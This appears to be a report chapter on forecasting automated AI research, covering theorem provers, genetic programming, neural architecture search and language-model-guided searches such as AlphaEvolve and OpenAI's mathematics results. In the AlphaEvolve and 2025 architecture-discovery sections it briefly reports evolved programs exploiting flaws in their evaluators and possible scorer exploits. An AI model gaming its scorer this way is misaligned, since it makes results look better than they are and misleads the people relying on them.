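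The main reason is that deriving consequences from a handful of axioms is a small part of modern algebra. As Avigad describes it, algebraists want to classify structures, explain them in terms of their parts, and invent new structures that simplify earlier results. All of this draws on a large body of existing theory, but EQP could handle only equations. It could not propose concepts, as AM could, or decide whether a question was worth asking. Its success also did not change the program, so EQP would have started its next problem with the same heuristics.

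Provers were of limited use even to people who were already writing proofs for computers to check. Avigad asked colleagues and found that most of those he thought best at this work used very little automation. He reasoned that they had to write some steps by hand anyway, and so came to know the library of existing results well enough to write the rest too.

But automated reasoning kept improving. It became important in checking hardware and software, and some later programs solved mathematical problems that had been out of reach. One such problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* so that no two numbers (which may be equal) and their sum all have the same colour. Golomb and Baumert showed in 1965 that the largest possible *n* with four colours is 44. In 2017 Marijn Heule showed that with five colours it is 160. He used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment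 of true and false can satisfy a list of conditions.

Getting from four colours to five took 52 years because the search is so much larger. There are about 10^27 ways to colour 45 numbers with four colours, and more than 10^112 ways to colour 161 numbers with five. Neither search tried every colouring, so the ratio of about 10^85 overstates the difference in difficulty. But computing power grew by far less than that in those years, so much of the gain probably came from better ways of ruling out large groups of colourings at once.

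The record therefore supports narrow improvement much better than a stall. Loss of interest was at most a small factor, since the field kept its researchers and had held an annual competition for provers for about 30 years by the time Avigad wrote. He thinks the largest remaining obstacles may be social, because mathematicians and computer scientists have different standards and incentives. More cooperation might have led to more applications, but it would not have given EQP a way to choose questions.

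Avigad's verdict already needs updating. Johndrow's *From Proof to Program* describes new AI tools that are changing how mathematicians work, and a Carnegie Mellon group, centred on Avigad, that combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof keep the exact proof checking of the older programs but use a learned model to propose proof steps. Because of this change in method, the new progress is not simply the old trend resuming after a delay.

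### How genetic programming works

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs. It stores each one as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The evaluator runs every program and gives it a score, usually called its fitness. Three operations then produce the next generation:

- Selection picks parents, with better programs more likely to be chosen.
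- Crossover swaps a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch of the other.
- Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

Suppose the aim is to find a formula that gives the same values as *x*² + *x*. One parent is (*x* × *x*) + 3 and the other is 2 × *x*. Their total absolute errors at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 6 and 8. If crossover swaps the 3 in the first parent with the *x* in the second, one child is (*x* × *x*) + *x*, which has no error. The other is 2 × 3, which has an error of 16.

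In genetic programming, crossover swaps parts of programs without using any information about which swap will help. Selection discards the failures afterwards, so the method depends on a fast evaluator and a great many tries. It also starts each new problem with random programs unless a person supplies better ones.

### Koza's claim about computing power

John Koza of Stanford University did more than anyone else to develop genetic programming. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that Koza considers as good as human work. They include new quantum algorithms, rediscoveries of electrical filters patented in 1917 and 1925, and rules, patented in the US in 2005, for tuning industrial controllers.

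A result counts as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria. These range from demanding ones, such as qualifying as a patentable new invention, to looser ones, such as matching something that people considered an achievement when it was first discovered, however long ago. The list of human-competitive results even includes a robot-soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 programs written by people. The list omits the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

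Koza's most important claim for forecasting is that the results became more substantial as computing power grew. He divides his group's work into five stages, each with roughly ten times the computing power of the one before:

1. toy problems
2. human-competitive results unrelated to patents
3. inventions patented in the twentieth century
4. inventions patented in the twenty-first century
5. new patentable inventions

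The total increase was 130,660-fold, or about 17 doublings. Koza says that the match between computing power and results is close but not perfect. He expected computing capacity to go on doubling about every 18 months, and predicted a growing flow of more impressive results. A run that took 80 hours would take about 48 minutes after ten years. (For twenty years he gives 48 seconds, but his own figure of 0.01 percent comes to about 29.)

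Much as in proof search, each step up takes ten times as much computation as the last. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years. Koza's group increased its computation faster than that by using more machines and longer runs. Its last tenfold increase came largely from letting a 1,000-node machine run for 28.8 days instead of a few. Another tenfold increase this way would have required a single run of more than nine months.

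Koza shows a correlation, but computing power was not the only thing that changed. During the 1990s his group also found ways for programs to reuse their own parts and alter their own structure. He notes that many of the successful projects used representations that engineers in the field already worked with. AM and Eurisko also owed much to their representations. In addition, people with small computers are likely to choose toy problems. Separating these causes would require running the early and late versions of the method on the same problems with the same amount of computing, and Koza reports no such comparison.

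### After 2010

If computing power had been the only limit, the forecast should have been easy to confirm. By 2020, a run as large as those that had reproduced recent patents should have taken less than an hour, and anyone could have done hundreds of them. But Koza did not extend the series himself. As of August 2026, the Genetic Programming Bibliography listed no article of his newer than his 2010 survey. The survey therefore documents growth up to 2010 but can't show whether it continued after that.

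Kannappan and colleagues, writing after Koza's survey, reported that researchers were applying evolutionary methods to increasingly difficult real-world problems, often with human-competitive results. They work in the field and had reason to be optimistic, but their account makes it unlikely that work in the wider field suddenly halted. Their report doesn't show whether results kept becoming more substantial with each tenfold increase in computing power.

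The evidence from genetic programming also best supports the view that improvement was narrow, although it is weaker than the evidence from theorem proving. Koza expected genetic programming to work best where people know exactly what they want but not how to program it, where an approximate answer is acceptable, and where good simulators exist. Unlike circuits and antennas, most research questions don't meet these conditions.

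A second likely limit, which Lenat also ran into, is that random changes work less well as programs grow, so much of the extra computing power goes to testing changes that fail. Genetic programming also competed for attention with neural networks, especially after their successes in image recognition in 2012. Loss of interest could therefore be one reason nobody tested Koza's forecast properly. Later researchers returned to the cycle of selection and variation, but used language models instead of random mutation to make the changes.

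## Case history: neural architecture search

Neural architecture search uses the same cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting as genetic programming, but it designs neural networks instead of circuits or antennas. Because its product is better AI, it is the closest precedent for autonomous AI research. Its benchmark scores also rose steeply, and from 2019 several groups tested how much of that rise came from the search.

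### How the search works

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes, and how the layers connect. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it learns from data, but usually not its architecture, so someone has to choose the architecture first.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave this choice to a second, much smaller network called the controller. One of their tests was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs that a network has to sort into ten classes. Their search repeats four steps:

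1. The controller writes a design one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors) and how many there are, from short lists of options.
2. The system builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. The network classifies 5,000 images held back from its training. Its accuracy, cubed, is the reward *R*.
4. The controller's parameters move in the direction (*R* − *b*)∇log *P*. Here *P* is the probability that the controller gave to this design, ∇log *P* is the direction that would make the design more probable, and *b* is a running average of earlier results.

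If a design gets 92 percent of the images right, *R* is about 0.78. If *b* is 0.73, then *R* − *b* is positive, and the controller becomes more likely to make those choices again. After a below-average design, it becomes less likely to repeat the choices that produced it. The controller is a proposer that learns from its own results, and the evaluator is a complete training run. Other groups used evolution instead, as in genetic programming.

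For CIFAR-10, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). They don't say how long this took, and later surveys disagree. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) says 28 days, which would mean 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days of computation.

The best network the controller designed had an error rate of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which cut the error to 3.65 percent. That was close to the best human-designed networks, the DenseNet family, which had reached 3.74 percent in one version and 3.46 percent in another.

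### Weight sharing

Almost all of the computation went into training thousands of networks and then discarding them. In 2018, ENAS avoided this by treating every candidate as a path through one large network. Candidates that use the same part of the large network share its weights, so ENAS can score a new candidate with weights that already exist. DARTS, another leading method, blends all the options at each point in the network, adjusts the blend by gradient descent, and then keeps the option with the largest share of the blend.

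Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated how long it takes to score one candidate on CIFAR-10. Full training took 4 GPU-hours, while weight sharing took about 0.8 minutes, 300 times less. The saving depends on an assumption few people had checked, that designs that do well with shared weights also do well when trained on their own.

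### Tests against random designs

Li and Talwalkar tested a search whose proposer learned nothing. They drew designs at random, trained each one briefly, kept the best quarter for training four times as long, and repeated this. With roughly the computing budget of DARTS, they evaluated more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and reached an average error of 3.03 percent, compared with 2.78 percent when they ran DARTS. The DARTS paper had reported 3.29 percent for random search after trying only 24 designs, so the fairer baseline cut DARTS's lead by about half.

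Random search did better still when Li and Talwalkar combined it with weight sharing. On Penn Treebank, a test of predicting text, it reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the published 55.7 for DARTS. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) But when they repeated the whole search with different random seeds, they got 56.5, a difference five times as large as the gap between the two methods.

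In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even weaker baseline, single designs picked at random. They ran each search method ten times and trained its chosen designs in the same way as the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the random designs averaged 96.5 percent accuracy. DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, beat that by less than half a percentage point, and a fourth method did worse than random. On Penn Treebank, the random designs did better on average than those from DARTS and NAO.

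Either the methods were searching badly or there was nothing much better to find. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used a set of 423,624 designs whose accuracy was already known. The best design in the set had 95.06 percent accuracy. In ten runs each, the best design that DARTS, ENAS or NAO found had 93.33 percent accuracy and ranked about 19,500th. So better designs existed, at least in this set, and the searches missed them.

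Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They compared the ranking of designs it produced with the true ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.195 for image networks and −0.004 for text networks. ENAS's proposer could learn from accurate scores. When they gave it the true scores instead, its chance of beating a random design on the same budget rose from 7 percent to 90 percent.

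*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets. It measured how much each method's designs improved on the average random design from the same set of options. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the method's designs were worse than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was 0.69 percentage points.

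Yang and colleagues then kept the designs random and varied only the training. Switching from the plainest training recipe to the most elaborate one, which added longer training and extra distortion of the images, raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. With the best recipe, one random design reached 98.15 percent, only 0.25 points below the best published result. They also trained 214 random designs drawn from the options DARTS uses, and all scored between 96.18 and 97.56 percent.

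Yu et al. and Yang et al. both concluded that people had chosen sets of options in which even a random design was good. Yang et al. added that most of the recent gains in accuracy came from better training recipes, which people had also developed. Li and Talwalkar didn't test either explanation, but they noted that the gains of one leading method, ProxylessNAS, could have come from its options, its search or its way of scoring candidates, and that the usual results tables didn't separate these sources.

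These tests are weaker evidence about the original, compute-intensive kind of search. Yang and colleagues included only methods that could search CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days. Zoph and Le had found that their controller beat random search on Penn Treebank when every candidate was trained separately. ENAS's improvement with true scores also suggests that learned search can work, but it then needs an evaluator as slow as the one weight sharing was meant to replace.

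### Searches that produced something useful

Some searches did produce lasting improvements. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le of Google ran an evolutionary search that began with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their Evolved Transformer matched the translation quality of a large transformer with over a third fewer parameters. In 2021 So and other Google researchers ran another search from the transformer and found Primer. Most of Primer's improvement over the transformer came from two small changes. One of these, squaring the output of a simple function inside each layer, later appeared in Nvidia's Nemotron-4 language models.

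AutoML-Zero (2020) tried to search for learning algorithms without a human-designed starting point. Its programs began empty and evolved from basic mathematical operations, and the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight. When the researchers evolved programs directly on harder image tasks, the best ones also used more modern techniques, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training. Finding these techniques from empty programs is impressive, although people already knew them.

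The Lion optimiser (2023), a rule for updating a network's weights during training, is probably the best example of a search that produced a new and useful AI component. The search started from AdamW, a popular optimiser, and the researchers simplified what it found. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

Architecture search also helped make networks that run fast on particular devices. MobileNetV3, a 2019 network for phones, came partly from such a search. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) explains that companies commonly aim for a specific response time, because slower networks can't be deployed and faster ones are usually less accurate. It therefore compares its search only with random networks within a millisecond of the target, a much fairer test than using random networks of any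 speed.

AutoML-Zero aside, these searches improved on designs that people already had, and people chose the problem and the measure of success each time.

### The "AlphaGo moment" of 2025

In July 2025 a group based mainly in Shanghai released a paper called *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title compares its results to a famous move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that human players hadn't expected. A later version has a more modest title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system in which language models propose an architecture, write its code, train it and analyse the result.

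The system worked on linear attention. In standard attention, every word of a text is compared with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In linear attention it grows only in proportion to the length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

The system tested 1,773 designs as very small networks, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the system's filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these at a larger size and counted 105 as better than any existing design. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

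Those are small differences for networks of this size. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (pieces of text). Xu and colleagues trained on only 15 billion tokens. In their results, Gated DeltaNet, a human design meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, and about four fifths of that gap came from a single benchmark. One of the five discovered designs scored below Mamba2.

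Selection may explain some of the best design's lead over DeltaNet. The lead was 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search, but only 0.25 on six new ones. But Mamba2's lead also disappeared on the new benchmarks, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

The discovered designs also train 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and use at least 40 percent more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text. The comparison gave every design the same amount of text, which favours slower ones.

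Xu and colleagues report that the number of record designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that breakthroughs grow steadily with computing power. But independent sampling would also produce linear growth. If 6 percent of candidates clear a fixed bar, twice as many tries produce about twice as many successes, even if none is better than the first. The linear growth shows that the hit rate held up, unlike AM's, but not that the search found better designs as it went on.

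To guard against scorer exploits, the system discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because the most likely cause was a bug that let the network see the words it had to predict. This safeguard is sensible, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

No independent replication seems to have been published. Xu and colleagues reran the system twice with a different language model, and the two runs followed similar paths. When each system was limited to 120 attempts, 37 percent of their system's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8 percent for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search program. This supports their pipeline, but it doesn't replace a comparison with random designs from the same options, which is the test that made the earlier methods look less impressive.

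The system still relied heavily on people's earlier work. It drew on notes from about 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each design's ideas, and it attributed about half to those notes and classified only 10 percent as original. Among the 105 best designs, under 7 percent of the ideas were classified as original.

### Language-model agents in 2026

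Later systems leave less of the work to people. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes the set of options itself, a step that had contributed much of the earlier success. The set has 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives each, which gives between a million and about 10^18 possible designs, and the system evaluates at most 160 of them. The experiments also include a random-search control, which the early papers usually lacked or ran badly.

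*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the agents' work to training data and training algorithms. In linear attention, its search starts from about 150 notes on 100 papers, and the paper reports a gain nearly three times Mamba2's. These figures match those of Xu and colleagues so closely that the two sets may not be separate evidence.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, released in October 2026, reports a new design found after only 63 evaluations. AI agents started from GDN2, a recent relative of DeltaNet that stores past input in a matrix. They added a second memory, a vector that gives the same background information to every query. The network updates the vector first, then uses only the vector's remaining error to update the matrix. According to the paper, the new design beats GDN2 and two other baselines, and remains effective at about 1.3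 billion parameters.

Zoph and Le needed 12,800 evaluations, Xu and colleagues 1,773, and this team 63. The tasks and starting points differ, so the numbers don't measure progress precisely, but a fall of this size is hard to explain without a much better proposer. However, people chose the measure of success in all three searches, and the two recent ones began with strong human designs.

### What a forecaster would have predicted in 2018

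At the end of 2018, the benchmark trend looked excellent. The lowest error from architecture search on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 3.65 percent in November 2016 to 2.08 percent in December 2018, and the compute needed for a search had dropped from more than 10,000 GPU-days to a few. At that rate, the error would fall below 1 percent in 2021. A forecaster might reasonably have predicted that automated search would also be designing most new networks by that year.

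The prediction about the error was, if anything, too cautious. By late 2020 the Vision Transformer had an error of about 0.5 percent on CIFAR-10. But people designed it by adapting the transformer to images, and much of its accuracy came from first training it on a huge collection of other images. The main advances in language models over the next few years also came from people making transformers larger and training them on more text, options that no architecture search included.

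The forecaster could have seen a warning in the trend. The error rate fell from 3.65 to 2.08 percent, and this 1.57-point drop was about half of what Yang and colleagues later gained on random designs by changing the training recipe. The trend predicted future error rates well, but it was a poor guide to whether machines or people would be responsible for the improvement.

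## The record of search guided by language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of human code, so they can propose edits that a programmer might try, instead of the random changes used in genetic programming. Since 2023, searches that use language models to propose candidates have produced new mathematics and faster software. More recently, language models have solved open problems without a fixed search loop.

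### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, from 2023, was the first well-known system of this kind. It looks for a mathematical object by evolving programs that generate it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this work as the first to show that language models could write code that helps discover provably correct new knowledge on an open scientific problem.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain why searching for a program that builds an object can work better than changing the object itself. Suppose the aim is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no triangles and no loops of four links. An ordinary local search adds and removes links, and can get stuck on a messy network that no small change improves. The best network has a short description in code, but many of the messy ones probably don't, so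 a search through short programs is more likely to avoid them.

FunSearch could evolve only one function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models didn't help. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and performs better with better language models (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). This matters for forecasting because AlphaEvolve can improve whenever general-purpose models do, even if nobody improves its search loop.

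A user gives AlphaEvolve a complete program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other good programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any instructions or papers that the user has supplied.
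3. A language model responds with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which favours good programs but keeps a variety of them.

In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier. The language model suggests a larger network to learn more complex features and a different optimiser to prevent overfitting. It then makes both changes in one edit, which crossover could do only by luck.

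### Evolving a program that searches

AlphaEvolve can evolve a solution directly, but for most of the mathematical constructions it evolved a program that searches for solutions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the quality of the solution it finds. Programs that search widely tend to do best at first, followed later by programs that make fine adjustments. The final solution often comes from a chain of several programs.

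Georgiev and colleagues point out that one slow call to a language model can start a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much was searched. A thousand programs that each try a million candidates try a billion in total. Some of AlphaEvolve's success comes from a model that proposes better programs and some from the huge number of tries, and the published results rarely show how much each contributed.

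They also used a "generalizer mode", which searches for a single program that works for every size of a problem. This is harder, but people can learn more from the result. One of the resulting constructions inspired a new paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study. For another, the reasoning system Deep Think derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into a form that a computer could check.

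### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve's, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's can.

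AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of the 16 matrix sizes in Novikov and colleagues' main results and equalled it for the other two. It started from a standard numerical optimisation program and rewrote it, in one example through 15 successive changes. For some sizes, results improved when the researchers added their own ideas to the starting program.

AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, up from 592. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

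Georgiev and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. They also documented where it fell short. They concluded that it was good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

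One of their experiments shows how much a small hint can matter. The task was to find a small set of points in a finite grid of *q*² points, subject to a condition on the lines through each point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, which is many more for large *q*. It soon came close to that target and eventually reached it. But the researchers could give this hint only because mathematicians already knew the answer, and nobody can reliably give such a hint for an open problem.

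AlphaEvolve also did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average, not counting the time the experts had already spent learning to use the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The evaluators also needed careful design, because some programs exploited their flaws, for example when an evaluator only checked that a function was positive at certain points instead of everywhere. Scores that rewarded near misses often guided the search better than scores that counted only complete successes.

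Georgiev and colleagues also compared an expensive language model with a cheaper one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input text and a thirtieth as much for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls on a fairly simple problem, but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. It never found the most elaborate constructions on the grid problem.

### Records for thirty dollars

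Such searches have become cheap enough for small teams to run. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. The problem is to fill as many squares as possible in a grid of *m* rows and *n* columns without filling all nine squares where any three rows cross any three columns. The maximum is called a Zarankiewicz number.

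Bhan and colleagues tried 44 grid sizes for which mathematicians knew only an upper limit. In three cases, the search filled enough squares to reach the limit, which settled the exact value (116 for an 11 × 21 grid, for example). For the other 41 sizes they report new lower bounds, but they knew of no previously published explicit lower bounds for these sizes to improve on. Each size cost about $15 to $30.

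The search also ran on seven grid sizes with known answers and reached the right number for only four. Few studies include a check like this. Seven cases are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the result suggests that some of the 41 new bounds are also below the true maximum.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports setting ten records on a public list at a total cost of $27.72. The task is to fit a given number of circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the packing program, a separate checker tested the results, and a rewrite was kept only if it improved the total score. The list's maintainer accepted all ten records, which were 2.4 to 5.4 percent better than the old ones.

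However, the starting program had already beaten all ten records before Sander made any calls to the model. Over 14 further rounds, the total for the 12 cases Sander tried rose from 59.39 to 59.98. At least three quarters of the gain over the ten old records therefore came from the starting program, a fairly simple optimisation routine, so those records were evidently weak. On the other two cases, with 26 and 32 circles, the system only matched the records or came within a millionth of them.

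The later rounds improved the program, but with quickly diminishing returns. The first $4.96 raised the total by 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 raised it by 0.02. When Sander tried the same approach on a different kind of optimisation problem, the model failed to produce working code 75 percent of the time.

### Reasoning models without a fixed search loop

AlphaEvolve finds examples that score well, but most of mathematics consists of proofs. Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, can attempt proofs directly. Crouzeix's conjecture, one of the topics in the 2025 study, shows the difference. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that two mathematicians published a solution in August 2026 and credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with a lead they followed. They developed and checked the final proof themselves.

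Some early claims about reasoning models were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

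The claims of summer 2026 were better supported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Each result comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently in total, although the programmer Simon Willison took this as the cost per solution. Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

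Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of 68 open Erdős problems, so the number of failures is known. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3 percent) within the allotted budget. With so few successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 10 percent.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists those in theoretical computer science and related fields. One claims a new limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size, a much more general question than how many multiplications are needed for two 4 × 4 matrices.

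The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 groups equal about 9 percent of that number, but this isn't a true success rate because one group can cover several problems, some of the proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

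### How far people have checked the manuscripts

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

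Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean versions. Checking is slow partly because some of the manuscripts are badly written. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

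Lean proofs still need human checking too, because Lean can confirm that a formal proof is correct but not that it proves what the paper claims. In September, the same model had produced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the model's Lean code didn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, but a different one.

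OpenAI announced three more results in late October. One would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Two of the three experts checking that proof helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. The manuscript for another result, in quantum physics, is 1,147 pages long, and its reviewers released it only about a month later. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical blog post, notes that the reviewers' assessments mainly check whether the Lean code matches the claims stated in words.

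For autonomous research, who chose the problems may matter as much as who solved them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work of choosing problems, which automated search has always left to people.

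### Whether the discoveries form a trend

Search guided by language models has clearly improved. In October 2025 OpenAI staff mistook the results of a literature search for ten discoveries, and a year later the company had hundreds of claimed results, many with formal proofs. The rate of improvement is much harder to measure, because there is no common scale for discoveries as different as fitting one more sphere into an arrangement in 11 dimensions, removing one multiplication from an algorithm, and proving a result about fluid motion.

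Counting discoveries doesn't solve this, because researchers choose which problems to try, and they prefer problems whose solutions take little compute to evaluate and whose records few people have tried to beat. Later systems also tend to be tested on problems that already suited the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, some of them taken from AlphaEvolve's own tests. This shows that other groups can reproduce much of AlphaEvolve's performance, but it is only weak evidence about problems outside that set.

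Published results often leave out failures as well. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a growing count of successes comes from a better success rate, more attempts or easier problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would also show whether the failures cluster in certain fields or kinds of question.

The number of samples needed is hard to compare across these searches, because the problems were different and in many searches each sample was a program that could itself try a great many candidates. FunSearch used millions of samples, AlphaEvolve uses thousands, Bhan and colleagues ran a few hundred rounds per grid size, and Sander ran 14.

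A trend is sound only if each model attempts the same problems with the same budget and the results are checked independently. Epoch's set could show such a trend if successive models attempt it under the same conditions, but a single result of 2 out of 68 isn't a trend. Checking is also a bottleneck when the answers are proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outside experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

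### Which parts of AI research have cheap evaluators

Some of AlphaEvolve's most useful results were in the engineering behind AI. It found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator based on past workloads evaluated candidate formulas, and measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated gain. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

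AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the work in a kernel, a small, heavily used program that runs on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It became 23 percent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The kernel therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instant version would save no more than that. AlphaEvolve saved proportionally more engineering time, replacing several months of work with days of automated search.

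*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar improvements to software that computes on encrypted data using Google's AI chips. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made one important operation 2.5 times faster and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times faster. The evaluator timed each candidate on real chips and rejected any that gave wrong answers. However, tests on selected inputs can't guarantee that a program is always correct, so a person still reviews the best version before it goes into the software library.

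Kernels, compilers, job scheduling and parts of chip design suit search guided by language models well because a computer can measure speed or wasted capacity within minutes, and researchers can usually test whether the new code still does the same job.

Network architectures, optimisers, training data and training recipes are harder to evaluate, because each candidate needs a training run. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. At that rate, 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 hours. That budget is enough to compare small models, but not to train a leading model for every candidate, so researchers have to assume that the design that works best in small models will also work best at full size. Earlier architecture searches made a similar assumption, that shared weights ranked designs correctly.

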